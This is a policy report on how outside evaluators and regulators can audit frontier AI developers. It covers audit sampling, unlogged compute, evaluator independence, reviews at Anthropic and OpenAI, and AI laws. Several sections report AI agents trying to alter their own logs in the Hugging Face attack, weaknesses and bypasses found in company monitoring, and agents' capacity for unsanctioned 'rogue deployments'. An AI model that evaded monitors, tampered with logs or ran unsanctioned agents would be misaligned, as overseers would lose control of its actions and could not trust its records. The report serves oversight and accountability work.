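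The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty record they examine. If they recognise only 80% of them, they need 373 records instead of 299. The auditor must also choose the records, from a list the company can no longer change, because the calculation is not valid for a sample the company picks.

Auditors can often find faults with a smaller sample by checking the records most likely to contain them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are faulty, and 80 of the faulty ones are among the 500 records of rushed releases. A random sample of 18 records from those 500 gives the same 95% chance of finding a fault. The auditor should still sample the other records, since the guess about rushed releases may be wrong.

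### What no sample can find

A random sample drawn from a list of training runs cannot include a run that nobody logged. Records can be missing even when a company is honest. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts of the Hugging Face incident because containers had reset and some jobs had ended early.

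If an auditor checks 299 transcripts from a large set with a similar gap and finds no misconduct, they can conclude that misconduct affects less than 1% of the surviving transcripts. But every missing transcript could contain misconduct, so the share across the full set could be as high as 10.9%. Checking more of the surviving transcripts can't bring that upper limit below 10%.

The auditor therefore has to compare the job log with an independent total from bills, power records or chip time. If the log of the invented company in the earlier sections accounted for only 78 million of its 84 million chip-hours, the other 6 million could have supplied about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation, enough to train a model just above the European threshold. The company might have an innocent explanation, such as idle chips, but it would have to produce evidence.

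An auditor can also start from the chips and work back to the log. They pick a random chip and a random hour, find out whether the chip was busy, and if it was, look for the job in the log that explains the activity. If unlogged work took up 1% of all chip-hours, 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding some of it. This requires a full inventory of chips and evidence of activity that doesn't come from the job log, such as power use or network traffic. Without that evidence, a chip doing unlogged work would look idle.

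### How long, and how often

A fixed period is easiest to plan, but the auditor may run out of time as they find something unexpected. A flexible period lasts until the auditor has completed an agreed set of tests, and needs a maximum length so that the work doesn't drag on. Continuous access leaves no gaps, but it takes the most staff, and auditors who work beside the same people for years may become reluctant to criticise them. The US nuclear regulator accepts that risk and stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

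If auditors make separate visits, a company that can choose the date may invite them when its records look good. If the date is fixed a year ahead, staff may behave better for a few weeks around it. A serious incident or a major release is a more useful trigger for a visit, but often only the company knows that one has occurred. Auditors who arrive unannounced are most likely to see normal practice, though the company may need time to arrange secure access.

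Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, whereas Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months, even in the most thorough version of their proposal. The two proposals are concerned with auditing different things. An annual review is probably enough to check whether a company tested a model before releasing it, provided that the company keeps the records, but it is much too slow for auditing monitoring software, which engineers may change from one week to the next.

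Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine governance periodically, return after major events, and use automated checks for software that changes often. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held.

### What the public learns

A company could keep the whole review secret, which might make staff more open with the reviewer but would give outsiders no assurance. It could instead announce only that a review took place. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, keeps its findings confidential, but a power station may disclose that it had a review. Readers might wrongly take such an announcement to mean that the company passed.

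A detailed report lets readers judge the evidence as well as learn the main findings, but it is more likely than a summary to expose security flaws or trade secrets. The most open arrangement that Homewood and colleagues suggested in May 2025 was to publish a summary and share fuller results in confidence with governments, customers and industry bodies. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues recommended publishing detailed reports at least every quarter.

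Under the proposal, the company could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any removals affected the conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings. More companies might then agree to an assessment, but the public would see fewer of the bad results. If a company insists on such a clause, the agreement should at least require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment, so that readers could notice a missing report and ask why.

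### What follows a bad finding

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways a company could respond to a review. It could carry on as before, delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. With the third option, a missing signature on a minor form could hold up a release. The second option seems more workable if, before the review begins, the company names the key areas and the actions it would delay.

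But they also say the company could decide where it falls short by selecting the findings it agrees with. That would remove much of the pressure to change, because a company could reject any finding that threatened a launch. It would be better to let the board settle disputed findings and to publish the reviewer's objection if the board sides with management.

Someone also has to be responsible for responding to the audit's findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a senior employee in charge of safety review them, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body. If that fails, particularly serious concerns should eventually go to a government body. Charnock and colleagues also want each company to publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and regular updates. The auditor should then test each fix using records created after it, since older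 records can't show whether it worked.

### Secrets, security and cost

Companies have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders this much access. An evaluator in the office may overhear an unrelated project or see a training method that a competitor would value. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count confirms the danger is real but doesn't measure how often an audit leads to a leak.

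Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than remote access, which may require a company to send credentials over the internet. On site, the company can issue its own laptops, log what evaluators open and check what they take away. It has to use these powers carefully, because an auditor is less independent if the company controls their notes.

Apollo Research has proposed ways to limit what a company reveals, according to Charnock and colleagues. It argues that the training data evaluators need is sensitive mainly in bulk, so a small sample would reveal little. Early pilots could also begin with tests that the evaluator supplies and the company runs on its own checkpoints. Such a pilot would be a reasonable start but weak evidence of compliance, because the evaluator would have to trust the company to use the right checkpoint and report the results honestly.

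Cost is a more serious objection for small companies, because some of the work is the same whatever the company's size. Besides the fees, engineers and lawyers have to find documents, answer questions and supervise access. AI-assisted analysis for the Hugging Face investigation cost about $400,000 in model usage alone, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire level 1 audit. But incidents are expensive too. OpenAI said the attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

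Homewood and colleagues report that employees sometimes keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or would lose money if a launch slipped. Anonymous surveys and private interviews may help. The company can also help by telling staff exactly what their confidentiality agreements allow them to say.

### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues point out that this pressure may be strongest for small firms, for which one AI company could be a large share of revenue. Firms that sell the company other services have a similar conflict of interest. A firm also has a reputation to protect, but that matters only if someone eventually discovers its mistakes.

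The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for their credibility. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties with the companies they assess, and refuse any payment or other reward that depends on the result.

These conditions would rule out the worst arrangements but, as summarized there, they don't address who chooses the evaluator. A company could meet all of them, pay a flat fee, and quietly decline to invite back an evaluator who criticized it.

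Stronger rules could deal with this. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and at level 3 they require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the organisation that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States.

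Career rules for evaluators may also help. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Evaluators could accept a similar limit, or rotate between companies so that they don't become too close to one. Both are harder in AI than in banking because few people have the necessary skills, and an evaluator who rotates has to learn a new company's systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore put more weight on disclosing conflicts than on excluding everyone who has one.

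### What internal audit can add

A company can also set up its own auditors, separate from the teams they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that internal auditors report directly to the board, which approves their plan of work. In principle they can see any record in the company, so they are well placed to run checks that an outsider could repeat only occasionally, such as matching chip time with job logs every month.

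Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. An audit of a model gives the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but it goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of access controls, logging and incident response stay valid for longer. Governance changes most slowly and costs least to audit. An internal team could therefore examine the approval process once a year and test safeguards much more often. The researchers cite a major model release roughly every 110 days in 2024. At that pace, a team that tested safeguards only once a year would not test most releases until long after they came out.

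The company can staff the function itself, outsource it, or appoint an internal head who brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the last option because the company can keep its most sensitive information with its own employees and still get outside expertise. They acknowledge that independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving, founder-led company.

An outside auditor can save time by using the internal team's work, but should repeat a random part of it. If the internal auditors matched twelve months of chip time with the job logs, the outside auditor might redo two months they choose themselves, using the original bills. They should also ask the board for every internal audit report from the period, including those that management disputed, and check the list against the audit plan the board approved.

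## What reviews and self-reports have found so far

Outside researchers have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI several times, and both companies have published some of their own failures. Most of this work tested how AI agents behave and whether the company's monitors detect it. That matters a great deal for safety, but hardly any of the work checked whether the company had kept a particular promise.

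### When a company reports on itself

Anthropic seems to have made the clearest admission so far of breaking a safety framework commitment. It reported that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations late and fell short on its safety-buffer tests. Anthropic checked its own conduct, presumably with access to every record, and decided what to publish.

A company has little reason to invent lapses like these, so the admissions are believable, but the list may be incomplete. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the dates of the other evaluations, so readers can't tell whether it listed every late test or only the ones it noticed. Admitting a three-day delay also does the company little harm.

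Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year, but none appears to be public yet. OpenAI's self-reports mostly describe what its agents did.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's written risk assessments. The first review, published in October 2025, tested Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of sabotage, meaning deliberate harm to the work they were given. METR saw the drafts with and without redactions, and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment and commented on the redactions. Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions, so readers of the final versions can't see everything METR first objected to.

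METR avoided that problem in May 2026 by publishing two versions of its next major review. One reviewed the Risk Report as Anthropic first sent it, and the other anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR recommended reading the first. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) had some non-public material, including information from an earlier review, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

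The evidence included a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before AI could do all of the research itself.

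METR accepted the conclusion anyway. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that it couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. This is good evidence that the model was safe in this respect, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had adequate grounds for releasing it, because some of the evidence didn't exist at the time. An auditor judging the decision to release the model would have to disregard anything learned afterwards.

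METR could not check all the evidence Anthropic relied on, which included internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it had seen some of this evidence through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August, received more outside review. METR published a review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October and a review of its automated research section on 5 November. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

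These reviews are closer to the adequacy reviews described in the first section than to compliance reviews. Anthropic can meet its duty to publish a Risk Report on time even if METR thinks the report's argument is poor.

### Trying to get past the monitors

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing whether its monitoring would catch misbehaving AI agents inside the company. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. The exercise covered only some of Anthropic's monitors, so its results don't show how well the others work. METR published an account that month and included some findings in a May report. Anthropic could decide what non-public information to release in the May report.

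METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, the researchers found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them.

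The researchers assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. They published their findings three months later, on 22 October, without having verified OpenAI's fixes. Readers therefore learned little about the safeguards in place at publication, though they learned a fair amount about those in place in July.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had agreed not to disclose those redactions on their own. Readers therefore can't tell whether the summary omits a minor technical detail or a serious finding. METR and Redwood expect future arrangements to be more open.

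### Four companies in one report

Google and Meta have had less outside scrutiny of this kind, but both took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR itself chose to examine whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very resistant to security measures.

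METR assessed each company as a whole, whether or not it was about to launch anything. This approach suits checks on internal deployment, because a review tied to public releases may never cover a model that only employees use. But METR relied on the companies for much of its information about internal use, and it would have had trouble noticing if they left something out.

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR flagged a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions because it needed to keep good relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

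A company could also withdraw without an announcement until it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part, disliked what METR found and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, a report like this will make the industry look safer than it is. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

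### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a much narrower subject. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist describe the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They were trying to understand what the agents had done and why, so they did not test any of OpenAI's commitments.

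Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, but the count of agents covers only one week.

The investigators could not query the model involved, so they couldn't rerun the same situation with one detail changed to see whether it behaved differently. They also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to work largely from transcripts, which they knew were incomplete. The transcripts were too numerous for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues note were often unreliable.

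OpenAI could redact the findings. METR states that, apart from redactions it notes in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, though this relies on METR's judgement of what was important.

After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. This might be the most interesting event in the period for someone checking OpenAI's framework. People made that decision, and establishing whether it complied with OpenAI's rules would take a different investigation, with access to the messages and the names.

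### Eleven weeks on the pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's longest assessment at one company so far ran at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase was due to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

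The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, what used to be two years of progress takes about 12.6 months, with a range of 8.6 to 16 months across the interval. METR's broader estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

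Employees gave much higher figures: in informal polls on the company's Slack, they estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR calls three of these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says they finished training between July and October. Anthropic supplied these codenames for the assessment, and METR understands that the company uses different ones internally. An auditor matching METR's figures with Anthropic's job logs would need a list connecting the two sets of names.

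METR's result is directly relevant to the threshold for a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's policy, although METR was not checking compliance. That threshold depends partly on whether automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks it looks as though the threshold "has already been crossed".

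If she is right, Anthropic has met one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review of its Risk Report, and its conditional promise to delay development could also apply. But the measurements are inconclusive. The estimate of 1.9 is just under two, and the interval extends well to either side. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement, because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A low starting rate would make a doubling easier to reach.

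In any case, Anthropic itself determines where it stands against the policy. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, promised on 5 November to share the company's analysis, including that assessment, within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic does not appear to have published it by the end of the month.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, but a company could say the same about almost any evidence of how it trains its models. METR concedes that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than it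 should. A second reviewer could examine the unredacted evidence and publish only whether they agreed with METR, which would reduce the public's reliance on METR.

### The September pledges, and what Anthropic has done

On 12 September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators longer access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed it to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The phrase is ambiguous because employees don't all have the same access, and an engineer on one team may be unable to open another team's files.

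Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

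CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The 6 × P × D formula depends on the architecture, so METR might be able to estimate training compute only from the chips, with no second estimate to compare. UA.News, however, says Anthropic can remove the same three categories from a publication. If METR can see the architecture but not publish it, this problem largely disappears.

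METR's access is the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the second level receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is at this level, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

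The parties seem to have bargained over these terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Critics also point out that the companies choose their own evaluators. They have mostly chosen METR, which took part in every completed outside exercise described so far except SecureBio's. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes an obvious conflict of interest, but if METR tends to overlook a particular kind of problem, it may do so at every company.

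### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had not yet signed its agreements when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual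 property. He denies this.

OpenAI said on 9 October that the three safety researchers it had fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said the company would not argue about the details in public.

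Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the statements, because neither side seems to have published the investigation's findings or the messages at issue. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, even from people it has invited in. Whoever is right, the dispute could make later assessments harder. An employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question now knows that the company dismissed the last main contact and that he attributes his dismissal to his conversations with METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three said in their letter that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

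Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI didn't, and METR was one of the four organisations it signed agreements with on 16 November.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI divided the work by subject and described it as a first phase. The table combines the details that thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* report from OpenAI's announcement.

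| Assessor | What it will assess | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts, and monitoring records, from that run |
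| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Those tests |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear inside a model during training | The model's internal workings |

Apollo has given the most detail about its terms. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two public reports. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns but is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

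Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for working against OpenAI, that hard tests don't provoke such behaviour, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it, and that models have not attempted it during internal use. A single attempt would make the last claim false, even if it was never recorded. In the first stage, Apollo will see behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, which would not include any attempt they missed. To support the last claim, Apollo would need a random sample of unflagged activity and a way to find out what was not logged.

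Access to staff has attracted the most criticism. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even an approved employee's account is subject to the attestation rule. These terms make whistleblowers hard to protect, because an employee with a complaint about management would have to tell management about the conversation first.

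Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's Slack. She argues that interviews help evaluators find their own blind spots. Slack messages would also be valuable evidence for auditors, because people often make or explain decisions there before anyone formally records them. Korbak thinks OpenAI is quietly withdrawing Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mowshowitz takes a similar view, though he welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose good partners.

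OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can request a company statement about things they learn informally. In its announcement, OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House accord it signed in September, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy that commitment, but they are harder to reconcile with "employee-like access", because an employee can usually message a colleague without asking permission.

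The publication terms are better than those of the summer's monitoring pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and will list questions it couldn't assess. Readers may still get a conclusion without the evidence for it, as happened with METR's November report, but they would know the evidence was missing.

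### Which exercises tested a commitment

Someone who wants to know whether a company kept its framework can use only a few of these exercises directly:

| Exercise | Compute record | Deployment decision | Framework clause | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account of 2024 | No | No | Yes, but Anthropic checked itself | Test dates and methods |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments | No | No | Partly: the quality of a report the policy now requires | Evidence and reasoning |
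| Monitoring tests at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | No | No | Monitoring |
| Frontier Risk Report | No | No | No | Model behaviour and monitoring |
| Hugging Face investigation | No | No | No | Model behaviour |
| METR's study of progress at Anthropic | Partly: compute data helped explain a trend | No | Indirectly: the threshold for a highly capable model | Speed of progress |
| OpenAI's four agreements | None announced | None announced | None announced | Model behaviour, monitoring and testing |

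In the study of progress, METR used compute data to rule out one explanation for the acceleration. But nobody has reported adding up the compute used for one model and comparing the total with the company's chip time. None of these reviewers has publicly traced a particular checkpoint from its test report through approval to the day it was deployed.

This may not change soon. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers only alignment, control of internal agents, and how far AI speeds up research. These are sensible priorities for an organisation worried about losing control of AI, but they don't include checking release records. METR's six people at Anthropic may have enough access to check them, but neither METR nor Anthropic has announced that they will.

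## Obtaining evidence by law

The outside reviews described so far needed the company's consent. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack worked from seven questions agreed in advance. A government can ask questions the company would rather avoid, and can punish a false answer. But the new AI laws mostly require companies to write documents, and a regulator who wants the underlying records usually has to demand them separately.

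### What the laws require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially modified model | Much the same as in California | A summary of the training data; signatories of the code of practice also publish summaries of their safety documents where necessary |
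| What it reports privately | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents within 15 days | Summaries of risks from internal use; safety incidents within 72 hours | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents without undue delay |
| What the authority can inspect | No general right of inspection, but the attorney general can issue subpoenas | A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers | Documents, and the model itself, including source code |
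| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's fullest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain them through a records request.

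SB 53 lets a company redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator who later obtains the full text can check whether the redactions were justified. The law has no similar rule for job logs, and it doesn't require a company to account for all its chip time.

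In Europe, the Commission can require a company to supply documents or answer questions. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers aren't enough to assess compliance, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model and can use independent experts to do so. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

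These powers are much stronger than California's, and the fines are much larger. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million. But the articles on general-purpose models do not let the Commission search offices or inspect data centres, so it has to know enough to ask for a job log if it wants one. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

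The Commission's first binding information requests are an early test of these powers, and their usefulness will depend largely on what the Commission asks for. Frameworks and system cards would add little to what outsiders can already read. A list of every checkpoint of one model, with each checkpoint's test report and the date it entered service, would let the Commission trace deployed checkpoints to their tests, which no outside reviewer has reported doing.

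Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California, by contrast, only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, so a developer that hardly uses them can comply by saying so. Even with compulsory audits, the conflicts of interest described earlier remain if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rule

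The state said that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", of which the law recognises four kinds. Two require death or bodily injury, either after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights or after the developer loses control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

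The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation, which tests whether a model can break into systems, and some models tried to alter their own logs. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because a hacking test isn't designed to bring out deception of the developer. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

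SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a broader definition. It would have covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required annual outside audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Pho that Newsom should have signed it. The Hugging Face attack supports his view on reporting, although a broader definition would produce more reports of minor cases for state officials to read.

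If California's law had required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, the report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July. OpenAI had already described the attack publicly by then. A deadline that starts at discovery also does not address slow detection, as in the Australian Medicare case.

### Checking a law and checking a framework

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for cyber abilities before release. On 1 June, it changes this to "every major model", and on 2 June it releases a small model without testing it. An auditor would find no breach, because the company followed the version in force that day.

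An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would reach the same conclusion about the test but would also have to examine the change to the framework. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The company could therefore publish the new wording as late as 1 July, four weeks after the release. Until then, it would appear to the public to have broken its old promise. The auditor would need dated proof that the company made the change on 1 June and didn't invent it afterwards.

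California's law makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide most of what it promises. Anthropic wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". That is fair, but a company can still abandon them openly. The penalties could also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is hard to break.

European law instead requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk whatever its framework says, and the developer can't remove this duty by revising the framework. In the example, the Commission could ask whether releasing the small model untested was consistent with that duty. This is closer to an adequacy review, and harder to carry out because the company and the regulator may disagree about how much testing was enough.

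An auditor also has to establish which document the law applies to. Anthropic has designated its Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework for SB 53, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would probably not violate Anthropic's statutory duty to follow its framework. But SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic broke such a promise and claimed to have kept it, the claim could be illegal, unless it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

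OpenAI may also be subject to an agreement it can't revise alone. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement with the company when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If the report is accurate, the state could ask for the committee's review of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack and the date of that review.

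### What California has alleged against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The case is the best available test of what a state can get from an AI company that doesn't volunteer everything, but it is at a very early stage and no court has tested the allegations.

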